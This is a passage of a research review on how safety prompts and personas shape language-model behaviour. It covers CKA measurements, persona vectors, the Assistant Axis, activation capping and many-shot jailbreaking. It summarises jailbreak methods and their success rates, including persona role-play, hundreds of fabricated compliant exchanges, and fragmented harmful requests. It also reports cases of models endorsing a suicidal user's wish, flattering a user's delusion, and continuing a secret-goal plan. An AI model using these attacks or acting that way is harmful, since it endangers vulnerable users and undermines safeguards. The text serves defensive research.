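The difference between safety prompts and minimal ones was not statistically significant. Larger models showed the same contrast between persona and safety prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts changed 81.5 per cent of the layers, while safety prompts changed 9.1 per cent.

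Usama and Chang also compared restrictive prompts with a permissive one, "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." The CKA values for the two kinds of prompt rose and fell together across the layers, with an average correlation of 0.997. They conclude that restrictive and permissive instructions use the same pathways, that safety prompts act as late filters rather than constraining the core computation, and that this explains why jailbreaks keep working.

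### Testing that conclusion

The 100 questions were harmless, so a well-aimed safety prompt should produce a low figure, whereas a grumpy old man persona applies to every question. To show that safety prompts act weakly, the researchers would have to repeat the measurement on harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues did use harmful questions, and the safety prompts clearly moved the activations for those questions.

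The table's categories also mix different kinds of prompt. One of the four "safety" prompts is the permissive one, and one of the four "minimal" prompts is an empty text. If the empty text scores zero, the other three minimal prompts average about 6.5 per cent, which is even closer to the safety prompts. Excluding the empty text therefore favours the paper's conclusion.

Usama and Chang tested whether the changed layers affect behaviour, but only on ten programming tasks, such as writing a function that reverses a string. They replaced the activations in the five most changed layers with activations from a run without the system prompt, and measured how much of the output still looked like code. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the output more than doing the same in the five least changed layers. The test shows that CKA can locate layers that matter for the format of an answer, but not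 whether a refusal depends on the same layers or on as many of them.

CKA is also poorly suited to measuring the kind of change that a safety prompt is likely to cause. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, subtracting the average from each set of activations removes any constant offset between them. Suppose three tokens score 1, 2 and 6 along the refusal direction, and a safety prompt adds 3 to each, making 4, 5 and 9. Subtracting the average turns both sets into −2, −1 and 3. An ordinary steering vector therefore leaves CKA at exactly 1 at the layer where researchers add it, even if it is strong enough to make the model refuse everything.

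Real prompts don't shift every token equally, as Heyman and Vandeputte found for sycophancy, so CKA will still detect part of their effect. But Usama and Chang prove that the drop in CKA depends on the square of the change in the activations, so halving a small change cuts the drop to about a quarter. A change confined to the last few tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found the decision to refuse, would also have little effect on a comparison across all the tokens.

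CKA mostly reflects the large components of the activations. In an experiment with artificial data in *Geometric Stability* (2026), deleting only the largest component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.27. But small components can matter a great deal to what a network can do. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97 per cent of the components before CKA showed a larger difference than it does between two separately trained copies of BERT. By then, the accuracy of a classifier that used the activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, with 50 per cent expected by chance.

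Ding and colleagues used a different cut-off from Usama and Chang, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't apply to Usama and Chang's results, though CKA's weakness still does. Usama and Chang checked their results with a second measure, Procrustes distance, which agreed with CKA almost perfectly. This is only partly reassuring, because in Ding and colleagues' test Procrustes distance also failed to detect the loss of about 85 per cent of the components.

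The cut-off of 0.95 adds to the problem. To see how much CKA varies by chance, Usama and Chang compared halves of the data under identical prompts and got an average of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The cut-off is therefore about 16 standard deviations below the average ((0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003), not about 300 as they state. A cut-off this low makes false positives very unlikely, but it also misses real changes. A layer with a CKA of 0.98 would count as unchanged, even though it would be nearly 6 standard deviations below the chance average. With a cut-off of 0.99, the average penetration of all prompts in the smallest Qwen model rises from 3.6 to 10.3 per cent.

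The comparison with the permissive prompt fails for a related reason. Matching profiles show that two prompts change the same layers by similar amounts, but not in which direction. The drop in CKA depends on the square of a small change, so adding 2 along the refusal direction lowers CKA about as much as subtracting 2. "Never provide harmful information" and "You have no restrictions" could therefore push a model in opposite directions and still have nearly identical profiles, which is roughly what we should expect if both act on refusal.

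Usama and Chang's own classifier could identify the kind of prompt even at layers where CKA stays close to 1, which suggests that CKA misses some changes. Only an intervention on harmful requests could show whether these changes affect what the model does.

### Cases where a prompt seems to improve judgement

A safety prompt can have a large effect on behaviour. Zheng and colleagues tested eight models on harmful requests from AdvBench. Llama 2's official prompt cut the average share of requests the models answered from 49.4 to 10.3 per cent. When the researchers added a string of characters designed to defeat refusals, the prompt still cut the share from 54.1 to 13.3 per cent. They had optimised the string on Llama 2 and reused it on the other models, so an attacker who tailored it to each model and its safety prompt would probably do better.

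Zheng and colleagues also used training to improve the prompt. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. The training pushed harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. The share of AdvBench requests answered fell from 10.3 per cent with the original wording to 1.4 per cent with the trained prompt, and refusals of new harmless questions fell from 7.1 to 2.0 per cent. These averages correspond to a rise in d' from about 2.7 to about 4.3.

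The right input can make a model's refusals much more accurate without any change to its weights. The models could tell which requests to refuse, but the prompt's ordinary wording didn't fully bring out this ability. Nobody can type the improved input, because it consists of adjusted numbers rather than words. When the researchers looked for the words closest to those numbers, they mostly got the original prompt back.

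The best case for an ordinary written prompt comes from Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. They scattered the fragments through up to 64,000 tokens of text from old books, then asked the model to describe "the complete procedure" based on the inserted facts. The model had to work out the harmful aim before it could refuse.

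When the harmful request appeared word for word, fifteen models avoided fulfilling it in 100 per cent of cases without surrounding text and in 95 per cent with the longest text. When it was split into fragments, the figures fell to 55 and 42 per cent. GPT-oss-20b assembled harmless procedures from four fragments every time, even at the greatest length, but avoided fulfilling the harmful ones in only 40 per cent of cases, so difficulty in assembling the fragments doesn't explain the drop.

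Fu and colleagues then used a system prompt to ask three of the models to consider, before answering, whether the combined information could cause harm. They also gave the models 100 harmless but sensitive questions at each of three context lengths.

| Model | Harmful aims not fulfilled, no safety prompt | With safety prompt | Harmless questions refused, no safety prompt | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
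| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

The prompt helped all three models a great deal. GPT-oss-20b and GPT-5.2 also refused more harmless questions, but their gain was larger than a lower threshold for refusing would predict on its own. When the figures are treated as hit and false alarm rates, d' rises from 2.1 to 3.1 in GPT-oss-20b and from 2.8 to 3.4 in GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1 became much safer while refusing slightly fewer harmless questions, which a greater readiness to refuse can't explain.

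However, the two rates use different standards. The study counts an answer to a harmful request as safe unless it fully meets the harmful aim, but it counts a harmless question as refused only if the model declines completely. A prompt that made every answer vaguer would therefore seem to improve judgement. This could explain some of GPT-4.1's gain, though a rise from 20 to 76 per cent seems too large to be due to vagueness alone.

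A plausible reason why this prompt would improve judgement, when most of Gupta and Tanwisuth's did not, is that it told the models to carry out a check they often skipped. At low effort, GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning showed a failure to recognise the assembled aim as harmful in 72.7 per cent of its answers to fragmented requests, compared with 13 per cent at high effort. If a model can judge the aim but doesn't always do so, a reminder can make a real difference. It should add much less when the harmful request is in plain view.

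This result is expected if an instruction gives the model a goal, since the model applied the instruction to an aim that nobody had stated. The rival view can also explain it, because about half of the split requests still contained a fragment that hinted at harm, and a more active concept of harm would make a model more sensitive to such hints. To decide between the two views, the researchers could compare the prompt's effect on requests with and without a hint. If the prompt helps just as much when every fragment is innocent, sensitivity to suspicious words is a poor explanation.

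A prompt can also improve the refusals themselves. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters a long system prompt based on crisis counselling. The prompt instructed the model to acknowledge the person, refuse gently, suggest a step that might help, and name professional services. On 500 risky messages about subjects such as suicide, drugs and violence, the average quality score was 92.0 out of 100 with this prompt and 71.9 with "You are a helpful assistant". Part of this gain was guaranteed, because the scoring rewards psychological grounding and referrals, which the prompt requests. Still, a person in crisis is better off with a telephone number than with a bare refusal, and d' and c would not measure that difference.

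### What "shallow" can mean

Usama and Chang call the effect of safety prompts shallow because, on harmless questions, these prompts leave the relations between tokens nearly unchanged in most layers. The term fairly describes what they measured. Penetration measures how many layers change, regardless of where they are, so a shallow effect need not occur late in the network. In Mistral 7B, system prompts cause the sharpest change within the first 6 per cent of the layers.

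A small change in a model's activations can cause a large change in its behaviour. Arditi and colleagues turned refusal on and off by changing a single direction in the activations. A model can also refuse one dangerous request while its computation for everything else stays the same. A developer would usually want a safety prompt to be shallow in this sense.

"Shallow" can also have a more worrying meaning, that other text can easily displace the instruction. Safety prompts may well be shallow in this way too, but CKA doesn't measure it. The instruction to answer as a Shakespearean actor changed 61 per cent of the layers, yet a single later request for plain English might still override it. Testing how firmly an instruction holds requires experiments in which something else in the context conflicts with it.

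## How a persona displaces the default Assistant

A character description can compete with a safety instruction. If a prompt contains "Never give harmful information" and the user then asks the model to answer as a ruthless smuggler, the context describes two speakers who would respond differently to the same question. Under the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, the answer depends mostly on which speaker the language model enacts.

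### Training as evidence about a character

According to the persona selection model, a language model learns many characters in pre-training, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the trained model behaves. Marks and colleagues expect each training example to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. This is how they explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. A prompt gives the model the same sort of evidence about who is speaking, but only for one conversation.

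Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that Pangolin, an invented assistant, responds in German, without any examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. It had learned a fact about a character and used it when responding as that character. A system prompt that says "You are a careful assistant" may work in much the same way, by invoking a character the model has already learned a good deal about.

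AI assistants also have traits that no developer would choose. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to mention hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover.

In a more controlled test, *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which pairs of characters reacted in opposite ways to the same trigger, such as someone forbidding a recommendation. Afterwards, the AI assistant reacted like the character who more closely resembled an assistant. Personas created by a system prompt took on traits in a similar way.

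Some behaviour doesn't resemble any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was true, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor with contradictory stage directions. They suggest that the nonsense strings that make models comply with harmful requests instead disrupt the model's ability to portray the character. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a bad performance.

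### Whether the character explains everything

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant. They describe a middle case between the two extremes discussed earlier (a network with no aims of its own and an alien mind playing a character). In this case, a simple "router" selects which character speaks.

Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system misleads the user even though neither character is lying. A safety prompt might likewise switch the model to a more timid or ignorant character without making the usual one more careful.

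One reason to expect personas to explain most of an assistant's behaviour is that post-training may mainly draw out abilities the model already has. Another is that reusing a character is an easy way to fit the training examples, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a persona.

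Some trained caution also appears where the Assistant isn't speaking. When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document on making anthrax, with nothing to mark it as a conversation, the model always changed the subject. Defenders of the persona view can explain this as the Assistant's traits leaking into other text, but developers still can't assume that everything learned in post-training disappears when another character takes over.

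Critics disagree about how far the theory will hold as AI advances. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay, grants that the theory is roughly true of today's models but argues that pre-training text contains no real superintelligence to imitate. A model trained to that level would have to extrapolate from human-like characters, and the result might not share human values. One reader replied that there need not be a sudden break, because motives that training has already strengthened would probably persist as the model improved. Safety prompts already face a smaller version of the problem, since a model told to be careful can draw on many examples of careful doctors but few of anyone managing a thousand copies of themselves.

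*Fictionalism about Personas* makes a more philosophical argument against two views of personas. Realists hold that a model playing a persona has the persona's mental states, and simulationists hold that it simulates the persona. The paper argues that realists can't explain how training would produce such states, and that simulationism, taken literally, runs into conceptual difficulties. It proposes that personas are fictional characters that the model generates. The disagreement matters for whether a model really wants anything, but much less for predicting when one character will replace another, since fictionalism is meant to explain the same behaviour.

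### How researchers extract a persona vector

If a model represents a persona, researchers should be able to find it in the activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding single traits. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows their approach. It starts with two system prompts, one that encourages a trait and one that elicits its opposite. The model answers the same 20 questions under each prompt. A language model then scores every answer, and the researchers keep only those that score at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the intended trait and for making sense.

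The persona vector, like the steering vectors described earlier, is the difference between the average activations of the two sets of answers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses a version that first averages each answer's activations over all its tokens at one layer. A persona vector therefore measures how the model's activations while writing differ between one system prompt and its opposite.

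According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's team found that system prompts, examples in the context and training data can all strengthen or weaken the same persona vectors. The training result is more informative than the system prompt result, which is expected because researchers use such prompts to make the vectors. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how training on a narrow harmful task moves a model along an "evil" vector, and how subtracting the vector suppresses the resulting bad behaviour. The paper's hypothesis is that such a vector is a gateway to behaviour that the weights already contain. If so, a prompt can bring out that behaviour through the same vector without any training.

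Persona vectors also form long before a model becomes an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four traits through the training of two open models. In OLMo-3, the vectors were present after 0.22 per cent of pre-training and remained largely effective for steering the post-trained model. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits but didn't erase the vectors, so an unwanted character can remain available in a model that never shows it by default.

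### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, including how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 answers per role.

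A language model judged whether each answer took on the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations, making separate vectors for full and partial role-play where there were enough answers, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model. They then used principal component analysis, as Zheng and colleagues did for their plots. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70 per cent of the variation, a small number for activations with thousands of dimensions.

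The leading component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The researchers located the Assistant using answers to the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one, such as an instruction to respond as itself. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the Assistant was 0.03 from the end of the leading component. On the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

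In these models, the largest difference between characters is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant. Repeating the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles produced a similar leading component, running from traits such as "conscientious" and "calm" to "flippant" and "bitter". This suggests that the result is not just an artefact of the list of roles, which includes many ghosts and sea monsters.

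The paper defines the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for all fully played roles. In the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component in every model tested. The paper recommends using the subtraction for other models, because their leading component might represent something else.

To see whether post-training creates this axis, Lu's team gave the post-trained Gemma's answers to its base model and repeated the analysis. The components were almost identical in both models. This shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when reading their answers, but not that it uses the axis when writing. The team therefore also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and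 consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. The Assistant seems to build on helpful human characters from pre-training, with the idea of being an AI added later.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that certain features in a model's activations both distinguish the Assistant from a story and move the model between speaking as the Assistant and playing a role. A request to act as someone else may therefore work through some of the same features as a request for fiction.

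The axis covers only part of what a model represents. In ordinary chat answers, all the components of this persona space together explained 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answer.

### Roles that lead to harmful answers

Lu's team also tested whether the axis affects behaviour. They asked the models to play 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and then asked questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen in the role of a debugger gave its real name and said it was a language model. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it said it prayed to "the god of the code". Llama's and Gemma's answers also became mystical and theatrical under extreme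 steering.

Some jailbreaks get harmful answers by giving the model a role to play. Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question, drawn from an existing collection and covering 44 kinds of harm. When the models received only the question, they answered harmfully 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time. With the persona in the system prompt, they did so 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

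The scoring was fairly reliable, since the language model that judged the answers agreed with a human on 91.6 per cent of a sample of 200. Some of the harmful answers were repugnant opinions in the voice of the role, such as an author's plans for keeping women out of politics, rather than instructions for a crime. The persona also occupied the system prompt, where a developer would normally put a safety prompt, so the experiment shows how easily a persona displaces trained defaults but not how much a competing safety instruction would help.

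In this test, a description was enough to bring out an unwanted persona, whereas Bigelow and colleagues needed a series of examples. This fits the middle position described earlier, that the goal of avoiding harm belongs to the Assistant and disappears when another character takes over.

Steering the models towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, usually without making the models refuse. For example, Llama, playing a violent environmental extremist, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. The default Assistant can evidently redirect a request as well as decline it. This may help explain why Llama 2's safety prompt still worked after Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction.

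A character far from the Assistant isn't necessarily dangerous. Lu's team combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, measured each model's position on the axis, and then asked 440 harmful questions after each opening. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the Assistant seems to make harmful characters possible, and the rate of harmful answers then depends heavily on which character the model adopts.

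### Drift in ordinary conversations

A model can drift away from the default Assistant without being asked to play another character. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations on each subject for every pairing of simulated user and tested model, and gave the tested models no system prompt. The tested models stayed near the Assistant in coding and writing conversations, but all three drifted well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones, whichever model played the user.

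In one conversation, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of consciousness and mentioned their family was worried. Qwen was cautious at first but eventually told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama failed to recognise that a distressed user was in danger and endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. The users were simulated and the cases were selected, but neither conversation depended on a jailbreak.

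To find out which messages cause drift, Lu's team converted about 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning, then used the summaries to predict the position of the model's next answer on the axis. The predictions explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous answer. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

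The comparison isn't decisive, because a message about grief also reveals that the whole conversation is about emotional problems, where the model's position tends to be low. The summaries could therefore predict the model's position well and changes in it poorly even if the earlier messages mattered just as much. The researchers note that each user message depends on the conversation before it.

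Another example is more direct evidence that recent messages influence the model. Qwen began a conversation playing an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it answered several unethical requests. Then the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's normal range, even though the role description was still in the context. When the user next made a harmful request, about a false passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

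The messages that kept models close to the Assistant persona were mostly requests for small tasks, technical facts, edits and practical advice. Models drifted away from it when messages pressed them to reflect on themselves, demanded descriptions of their experience, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional pain. This kind of drift is therefore a bigger concern for a companionship app than for a spreadsheet tool.

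Drift can also lead a model back to the default Assistant. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports on models that played sarcastic or cold characters for 100 turns. The sarcastic characters became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold ones became warmer in all three models tested. In each model, the characters' behaviour converged on that model's default. Li and colleagues had earlier attributed the fading of prompted personas to the system prompt receiving a smaller share of attention as a conversation grows. A safety prompt could fade for the same reason, but the model would usually fall back to the default Assistant, which already refuses many harmful requests. The loss should be greatest where the developer's rules go well beyond the default, for instance in a medical product that must never suggest a dose.

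### Keeping the activations near the Assistant

Ordinary steering would push every activation towards the Assistant, including those already there. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the position on the axis falls below a minimum:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the minimum for h·v, the activation's position along the axis. Suppose v has a length of 1 and τ is 5. If h·v is 2, the difference h·v − τ is −3. This is less than 0, so the formula subtracts −3v, which is the same as adding 3v, and the position rises to 5. If h·v is 7, the difference is 2. This is greater than 0, so the formula uses 0 instead and nothing changes. Ordinary steering by 3v would have raised this second position to 10.

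Lu's team set the minimum near the average for normal Assistant answers. Capping was useful only when it acted on several layers at once, and the best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. These settings reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence barely fell, and a few rose slightly.

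When the troubling conversations were replayed with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously to the user with the theory of consciousness, and Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress. Qwen still played the information broker but refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

Capping has an advantage over a safety prompt whose contribution is fixed, because it restores the same minimum however strongly the role pulls the model away from the Assistant. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, enough opposing text can outweigh any fixed contribution. Many attacks worked despite capping. If capping cut the lowest and highest original success rates by 60 per cent, between 26 and 35 per cent of attacks would succeed. The researchers also chose the settings using the same kind of jailbreak that they report on, so the cut might be smaller on a new collection of jailbreaks.

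Some harmful behaviour must therefore persist even when a model's activations stay in the Assistant's usual range on this axis. Lu and colleagues suspect that a straight line is too simple to represent the Assistant, and that the weights may hold parts of the character that the activations don't show. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an online service usually can't add it.

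### The model's picture of the user

A model also forms an impression of the person it is talking to. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues tested whether this impression affects refusal in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had another language model reword harmful requests to make the harm less obvious, and kept 100 for the test. Llama answered, or showed willingness to answer, 39 per cent of them.

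The researchers made steering vectors for types of user, such as selfish, altruistic, law-abiding and power-seeking people. Subtracting the "selfish" vector at one layer raised the response rate to 52 per cent, while subtracting a vector for refusal raised it to only about 42 per cent. They conclude that changing how the model represents the user can raise the response rate more than acting on refusal directly.

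That conclusion probably depends on the refusal vector they used, which they built from paraphrased yes-or-no questions about whether to respond. Arditi and colleagues derived theirs from harmful and harmless requests, and removing that vector had a far larger effect on the same Llama model. The experiment still shows that the model's impression of the user can influence refusal, even when the request stays the same.

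Users had less success when they described themselves. The researchers placed about 100 first-person statements, such as "I value intellectual integrity", before each request. Of the well-meaning descriptions, only the one of a curious person significantly raised the response rate. The descriptions also tended to make Llama refuse harmless requests. Perhaps such a long list of the user's virtues makes the model more likely to treat a request as suspicious.

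Ghandeharioun and colleagues then investigated why steering worked. They copied the altered activations into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. When they had subtracted the "selfish" vector, the model explained a request for misinformation as part of a "fictional study" to make readers think critically. It also rated the user's motives as good more often than when they had added the vector. Steering seems to have changed how the model interpreted the request as well as how readily it refused.

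Some safety prompts leave room for judgement. "Refuse requests from people who intend harm", for example, depends on the model's view of the user's intentions, and other text can change that view without mentioning the rule. A persona can weaken such an instruction either by replacing the character who follows it or by making the user seem harmless.

### Tests on 2026 models

Lu and colleagues studied open models with up to 70 billion parameters and no reasoning mode, and note that none was a frontier model. Current models resist many simple jailbreaks much better. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

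| Type of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, including role-play and codes | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated search guided by the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A standard role-play template evidently no longer works well against Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. But the figures in the top row combine six disguises, so they don't give a separate success rate for role-play. The persuasive rewordings also include some role-play, along with appeals to authority and hypothetical cases. Fable 5.1 was far more vulnerable to these than its predecessor, but Franco used a different attacking model against it, which may explain part of the difference. We can't compare these rates directly with the 65 to 88 per cent in Lu's experiment, because the requests and the judging were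 different and Lu put the personas in the system prompt.

Milder changes in character are still common. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. They copied the context at various points and used the copy to ask the model a brief unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model would typically say it had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length, but might choose Python after the real session. A judge scored the answers from 0 for a drifted character to 3 for the usual Assistant.

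In the main comparison of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 barely changed. Newer models aren't necessarily more stable. In a later test in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points, GPT-6 lost almost none, and Fable 5.1 was in between.

These results seem to contradict those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed close to the Assistant while coding, but the two teams measured different things. Lu's team tracked activations during answers about code, while Ding, Yu and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards and scored the style of the answers. A model with a favourite language is also very different from one that helps with insider trading. The size of the measured effect depends heavily on the judge. Five judges scored Claude Sonnet 5's answers across 57 sessions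 and disagreed even about whether the model had moved away from the usual Assistant or closer to it.

The drift generally appeared early in a session and did not keep growing. An exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it is an AI and gave an example of the required format brought nearly all the models back to the usual style. On other formatting tasks, a similar exchange that didn't mention the model's identity worked just as well, so the reminder's content may matter less than its position near the end of the context.

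## Jailbreaks and conflicting instructions as tests of the two views

A persona can displace a safety instruction by giving the model a character who wouldn't follow it. Long runs of examples, harmless requests about format, strings of nonsense and instructions that contradict the developer's can have the same effect without describing a character.

If a safety prompt only makes a concept more active, more competing text should weaken its effect more, text in favour of safety should restore some of that effect, and the size of these changes should depend on what the text means. A system with the goal of avoiding harm should yield to competing text only when it has some reason to, or when something stops it from working properly.

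### Hundreds of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) placed hundreds of invented exchanges before a harmful request, each showing an assistant answering a question it should have refused. Claude 2.0 resisted after five exchanges but consistently complied after 256. About 128 examples were enough to make all five tested models, including GPT-4, give the harmful answers on a questionnaire about traits such as psychopathy.

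The effect followed a power law:

−log P = C·n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of the harmful answer and n is the number of examples. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly the examples make it more likely, and K is the lower limit that the left side approaches. The table uses invented values, with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 for the original model.

| Examples | Original model | After training that doubles C | After training that cuts α to 0.1 |
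|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |

Doubling C means that an attacker needs four times as many examples, but the attack still works if they fit in the context. Cutting α nearly stops the model from learning the behaviour. Anil and colleagues found that both ordinary post-training and extra training on attacks with up to ten examples raised the starting point but left α almost unchanged. Harmless tasks such as trivia questions also followed power laws, and the researchers suspect that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning.

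Later work by Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, was more successful. They retrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 4,000 conversations, some of which were attacks that gave up to 65 examples of bad answers but ended in a proper one. After retraining, adding examples no longer made a bad answer more likely on three of four test sets. The longest attacks tested, with 28 or 48 examples, almost never worked, and the model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

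The two studies may disagree about α because the later one trained on much longer attacks. It also tested no attacks longer than the longest in its training data, so the slope might not stay flat for longer ones. On the test set where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery project that attacks would start to work again at around 256 examples.

Whether the jailbreak works depends on the content of the examples, which fits the first view well. When Anil and colleagues used only examples about discrimination, Claude 2.0 still refused requests for deceptive content. A mix of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. A model that infers a concept from its context should infer an assistant with one particular fault from the narrow examples and an assistant that answers anything from the varied ones.

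In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a mathematical model with two modes, one safe and one harmful. Each harmful example adds to the log odds of the harmful mode, and each benign example subtracts from them. They tested it on newer language models, using examples whose text they had also perturbed to strengthen the attack. GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers 10.8 per cent of the time with no examples, 29.2 with four, 35.7 with eight and 46.9 with twelve. The rate was 26.2 per cent with eight examples from a single category of harm and 41.9 per cent with eight from different categories.

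Benign examples had the opposite effect. With two harmful examples and six benign ones, GPT-5.4's rate was 12.2 per cent, close to the rate with no examples. However, adding eight benign examples to every input as a defence lowered one Qwen model's average score on ordinary tasks from 72.1 to 70.4.

The steps aren't equal, though. In log odds, the first four harmful examples add about 1.2 and the next eight add only about 0.8 in total. Zhang and colleagues allow for some overlap between similar examples, and Bigelow and colleagues discount later examples in their crossover equation. Either correction would explain the pattern, so these results don't favor one over the other. They do show that the attack still worked on a commercial model in 2026, although developers had known about it for two years.

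### A warning against a few refusals

A developer can respond to such an attack with examples or with an instruction. Anil and colleagues tried both against an attack with 205 examples, which otherwise succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Placing sample refusals before the attack reduced its success rate to 54 per cent, while placing a written warning both before and after it reduced the rate to 2 per cent.

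In log odds, the refusals contributed about 0.3 and the warning about 4.3. If the effects of examples simply add up, a few refusals would count for little against 205 examples on the other side. It is much harder to explain why two short pieces of text would outweigh those examples. The warning may have changed how the model read the examples, which the crossover equation would represent as a smaller weight for each one. In that case, a safety prompt could do more than delay the switch to harmful answers.

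To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to measure the warning's contribution at many attack lengths. A fixed contribution would stay near 4.3, whereas a change in how the model reads the examples would have a larger effect as the examples accumulate. Anil and colleagues report a similar trend for shorter attacks, which is compatible with both views. Half of the warning also came after the attack, close to where the model starts its answer, so its position may explain part of its effect. A safety prompt at the top of a conversation doesn't have that advantage. The researchers left open how the warning affects harmless requests.

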